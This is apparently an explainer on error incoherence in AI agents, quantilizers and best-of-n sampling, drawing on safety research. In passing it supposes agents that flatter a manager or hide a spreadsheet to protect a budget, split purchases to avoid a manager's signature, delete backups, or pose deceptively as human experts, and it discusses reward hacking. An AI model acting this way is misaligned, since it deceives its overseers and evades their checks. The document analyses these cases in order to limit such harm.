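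### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent can fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by splitting a model's error into

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all the error comes from scatter around a correct average.

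They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks from SWE-bench and multiple-choice questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, so the variance there reflects both the changing examples and the random sampling of tokens.

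Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this, so the researchers also split the runs on each task at the median length. The longer runs were still more incoherent, though they succeeded about as often. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent in their errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias.

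From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure itself gives reason for caution. In the coding tasks, it compares the unit tests a program passes with a perfect result. For one unit test that the agent passes with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so

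$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

An agent that fails a test once in 100 runs therefore scores 0.99 for incoherence, even if that failure was deliberate sabotage. The finding about long runs still holds, because the success rates were similar. Agents with the same success rate can score differently: one that always passes the first of two unit tests and never the second scores 0, while one that passes each half the time scores 0.5. Longer runs evidently spread their failures over more of the tests.

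An agent can also pursue a constant aim through varied outputs. One that always tries to keep a budget from being cut might flatter the manager in one run and hide a spreadsheet in another. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have clear right answers and that measuring hidden goals remains an open problem. They think these tasks involved little reward misspecification, meaning training that rewards something other than what the developers wanted. They expect misspecification, where present, to become the main source of error as models improve. The prediction about accidents therefore applies best to agents whose training rewarded what the developers wanted.

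### What each kind of error means for an overseer

Suppose one agent always fails in a situation that arises once in 1,000 uses, and another fails with probability 0.001 in every situation. Both fail equally often. A tester who runs 100 situations 100 times each has only a 9.5% chance of catching the first agent's fault but is almost certain to catch the second's. If the tester instead runs 10,000 different situations once each, they are almost certain to catch both. Testing more situations is therefore better for finding faults than repeating the same ones, but the tester needs to repeat a situation to tell which kind of fault it is.

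A consistent error is easier to deal with once it has been found. A developer can reproduce it, block it with a rule and check that the rule works. A user who knows about it can look for it in the next plan. But asking the agent again or taking a majority vote doesn't help, because the agent will give the same wrong answer each time.

Voting helps when errors are inconsistent. If an agent errs in 20% of independent attempts, a majority of five is wrong at most 5.8% of the time. But Hägele and colleagues note that an agent usually can't reset the world and repeat an action, so a vote has to come before anything irreversible. Plans suit voting well because an agent can write five of them without changing anything, and an overseer can see where they disagree before approving one. Variation that arises after approval, such as in the wording of an email or the amount of a refund, needs a check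 on the action itself.

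## Quantilizers, which randomise actions to limit harm

Most of the random draws described so far help an agent find better options. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one for safety. Her paper *Quantilizers* (2016) describes an agent that ranks ordinary actions by their estimated value and picks at random from the best of them, instead of always taking the top one.

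### Why a maximiser finds the errors in its estimates

A maximiser always takes the action with the highest estimated value. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Estimates can be accurate on average and still mislead a maximiser. Suppose 1,000 plans are each worth 10, and all are estimated correctly except one, which is estimated at 50. The average error is only 0.04, but the maximiser chooses the overrated plan every time.

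Current language models have the same problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes judges that agree with the true reward on typical outputs but overrate a few rare ones. Training a model to maximise such a judge's scores can produce poor outputs that score highly, a failure known as reward hacking.

### A draw from the top tenth

A quantilizer needs an estimate of value $U$, a fraction $q$ and a base distribution $D$, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as that of a careful person. It draws from $D$ after discarding everything outside the top fraction $q$, ranked by $U$. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the probability of an action $a$ as

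$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the threshold,} \\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } a \text{ is at the threshold,} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it.} \end{cases}$$

The top tenth means a tenth of the probability, so even a long list of bizarre actions fills very little of it if people almost never take them. With $q = 1$, the agent imitates the base distribution $D$. As $q$ approaches zero, the agent becomes a maximiser over only the actions that have some probability under $D$.

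Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that the estimate leaves out. Since no action has a probability above $D(a)/q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

With $q = 0.1$, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and the designer doesn't have to know what the harm is. If $c$ is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, the same bound applies to the probability of the disaster.

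Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected estimated value. If a rule gave an action $a$ more probability than $D(a)/q$, and only that action caused harm, the expected harm would exceed the limit. Each action's probability can therefore be at most $D(a)/q$. To maximise expected estimated value, a quantilizer gives actions this maximum probability from the top of the ranking down, until the probabilities sum to 1.

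Suppose an agent has to cut a company's cloud bill, and the base distribution comes from plans that engineers wrote. Of these plans, 90% save $2,000 and 9.9% save $10,000. The remaining 0.1% delete the backups, which saves $30,000 but causes an average of $200,000 in damage that the savings estimate doesn't include.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of deleting the backups | Estimated saving | Expected damage | Net result |
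|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base distribution | 0.1% | $2,820 | $200 | $2,620 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | $10,200 | $2,000 | $8,200 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | $12,000 | $20,000 | −$8,000 |
| Maximiser | 100% | $30,000 | $200,000 | −$170,000 |

The expected harm rises by the full factor of $1/q$ because all of it comes from the top-ranked plan. If losing the backups cost more than $820,000, the company would do better to imitate its engineers than to use $q = 0.1$. The guarantee limits expected harm only relative to that of the base distribution, so a designer needs some idea of the base distribution's expected harm to choose $q$ sensibly.

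### One draw for the plan or one for each step

Suppose the agent's task takes five steps. It can draw a whole plan from the top tenth of plans, in which case no plan is more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, and the expected harm grows at most tenfold. Or it can draw again at each step from the top tenth of possible next actions. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened before step $t$. The probability of a full run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's replies. The replies have the same probabilities in both cases, so they cancel:

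$$\frac{P_Q(\text{run})}{P_D(\text{run})} = \prod_{t=1}^{5} \frac{Q(a_t \mid h_t)}{D(a_t \mid h_t)} \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^5 = 100{,}000.$$

This worst case can happen when harm comes from a combination of actions that are harmless alone. Suppose that purchases above $1,000 need a manager's signature, and that one in ten of the clerks' orders is for just under that amount. If the orders are independent, five such orders in a row occur once in 100,000 runs. Now suppose an agent's estimate favours large orders that need no signature. If it draws each order from the top tenth, it will always spend nearly $5,000 without a manager seeing it. If it draws a whole plan of five orders from the top tenth of plans, it will do this at most once in 10,000 runs.

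To keep the tenfold limit across five separate draws, the designer would have to set $q$ to $0.1^{1/5} \approx 0.63$ at each step, which removes only the worst 37% of actions. Drawing separately at each of 300 tokens with $q = 0.1$ would raise the limit to a factor of $10^{300}$, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The bound for separate draws is very loose when a single step can do the damage. If each step has a 0.1% chance of deleting files under the base distribution, quantilizing it with $q = 0.1$ raises that to at most 1%. Over five steps, the chance of a deletion then rises from 0.5% to at most 4.9%, a factor of just under ten. More generally, the factor is at most ten when total harm is a sum over steps and earlier actions don't change how harmful later ones can be.

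The bound is also loose when the harmful actions are common. An action with a base probability of 0.5 can at most double in probability, so a sequence of five such actions can become at most 32 times as likely. If the base distribution already causes a disaster in 1% of runs, no agent can cause it more than 100 times as often.

When an agent draws a whole plan, the guarantee covers the run only if the agent carries out that plan, and agents often depart from plans that code doesn't enforce. If the plan has to respond to what the environment returns, the agent must choose all the branches in a single draw. Repeated use also brings the problem back, because a company that runs the agent every day makes a separate draw each time. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the harm depends on how five daily plans combine, the worst-case factor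 is again 100,000. The clerks' orders show how a designer can be wrong to assume that each day's harm is separate.

### Choosing a base distribution

Nobody can write down the probability of every action a careful person might take. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model instead, with a prompt that asks how a good person would do the task. The model may then write as someone who mistakenly believes he is good. Asking for an unusually capable person makes the answers more useful but also makes harmful ones more likely. The post also raises the concern that a large number of samples will eventually include the output of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. If one output in 10,000 is like this and the estimate ranks it first, an agent that takes the best of 100 samples will choose it about 1% of the time.

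Ordinary actions can also do serious harm that the benefits of other ordinary actions happen to offset. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden cost of 100, so the average effect is zero. If the plans with hidden costs also have the higher estimated utility, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ will choose only from those plans and lose 100 every time. The theorem still holds, because the expected cost has only doubled from 50 to 100, but the agent has lost the benefits that made the base distribution acceptable. MIRI names actions with very high or very low expected utility as a weakness of Taylor's method.

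Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the estimate's error. Quantilization has the best guarantee when the estimate may be far too high but can be too low by only a limited amount. If the estimate may be far too low but can be too high by only a limited amount, either the maximiser or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

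Another objection is that a quantilizer gives up too much performance. *New paper* concedes that an agent which avoids extraordinary strategies will bring fewer benefits as well as fewer risks. Taylor's partial answer is "targeted impact", in which the designer requires low impact only within a restricted domain and lets the agent have large effects elsewhere. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether this improves the trade-off, because the resulting algorithm appears to be the same. The post concludes that quantilizing a language model adds little, since whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful than the model also makes it more dangerous. One commenter replied that quantilizers should instead be compared with agents that optimise without any base distribution, and may well be safer than those agents, provided the training data are safe and the task doesn't need much filtering.

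A quantilizer might also satisfy its goal by building a maximiser to do the work. MIRI replies that it will avoid this if the base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2015, because people routinely hand tasks to AI agents and a model trained on their behaviour would learn to do the same.

### An experiment with faulty scores

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated control tasks by giving the agents a flawed reward and measuring their true performance separately. In Mountain Car, the agent had to drive out of a valley but earned reward for being far to the right. In Hopper, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score, which an agent can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true measure subtracted a penalty for doing so.

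Carey's quantilizers randomised over whole episodes. He ranked recordings of people playing (901, 3,835 and 380 for the three tasks) by the flawed reward, kept the top fraction and trained neural networks to imitate those. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the flawed reward.

The maximisers earned high rewards but did badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers beat them in all three tasks. Only the Hopper quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than plain imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is therefore too strong. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, but the top 1% of its recordings is about four games, which may be too few for a network to learn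 from.

The experiment is also weak evidence that randomness itself helps. In Hopper, the trained network moved each joint by the average of its predicted movements, so the agent did not randomise its actions while it ran. It did better there because it had imitated better examples.

### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

A common way to get better answers from a language model is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ whole answers and a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, picks the one with the highest score. Here the model's own output probabilities serve as the base distribution. An answer can win only if it is among the $n$ samples, and each sample is that answer with probability $D(a)$, so

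$$P(a) \le n\,D(a).$$

Best-of-10 therefore has the same worst-case factor as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. The same argument applies to any other way of choosing among the samples, even a malicious one. The argument requires the model to sample its answers, because greedy decoding would give ten nearly identical candidates.

In the cloud example, the best of ten plans deletes the backups in 1.0% of runs, the same as the quantilizer, but the average estimated saving is $7,410 instead of $10,200. In 35% of runs, none of the ten plans comes from the top tenth. To get closer to a true quantilizer, a scaffold can have the model write 100 plans and pick one at random from the best ten. Each sample then has at most a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, so the factor is still at most 100/10 = 10. This takes ten times as much generation, and the amount of computing needed is one of the objections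 in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. Finding an answer in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples, and the same computing power might be better used to run a stronger model.

Raising $n$ is like lowering $q$, and either can go too far. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which people disagree in real data. Best-of-n made the answers worse once $n$ exceeded 16. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where true reward starts to fall. As $n$ grows, true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall at first and then recover, so a developer must measure true quality to know whether a moderate $n$ is best.

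The same paper studies two methods that add randomness to the selection. Soft best-of-n chooses the final answer by a softmax draw, much as DORA Explorer chooses among commands. Best-of-Poisson makes the number of answers random, and its worst-case factor is the average number of answers. Neither has a quantilizer's optimality guarantee, but both let a developer adjust how strongly the reward model influences the result.

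Other recent work tries to correct the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of answers that look unlike the model's typical ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* has experts label extra examples and recalibrates the judge on them. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking persisted when the labelled examples were the model's own typical outputs, but fell when they covered what the model might produce after further training. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking when success is measured by win rate in pairwise comparisons. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss, so it would not suit an agent that might delete the backups.
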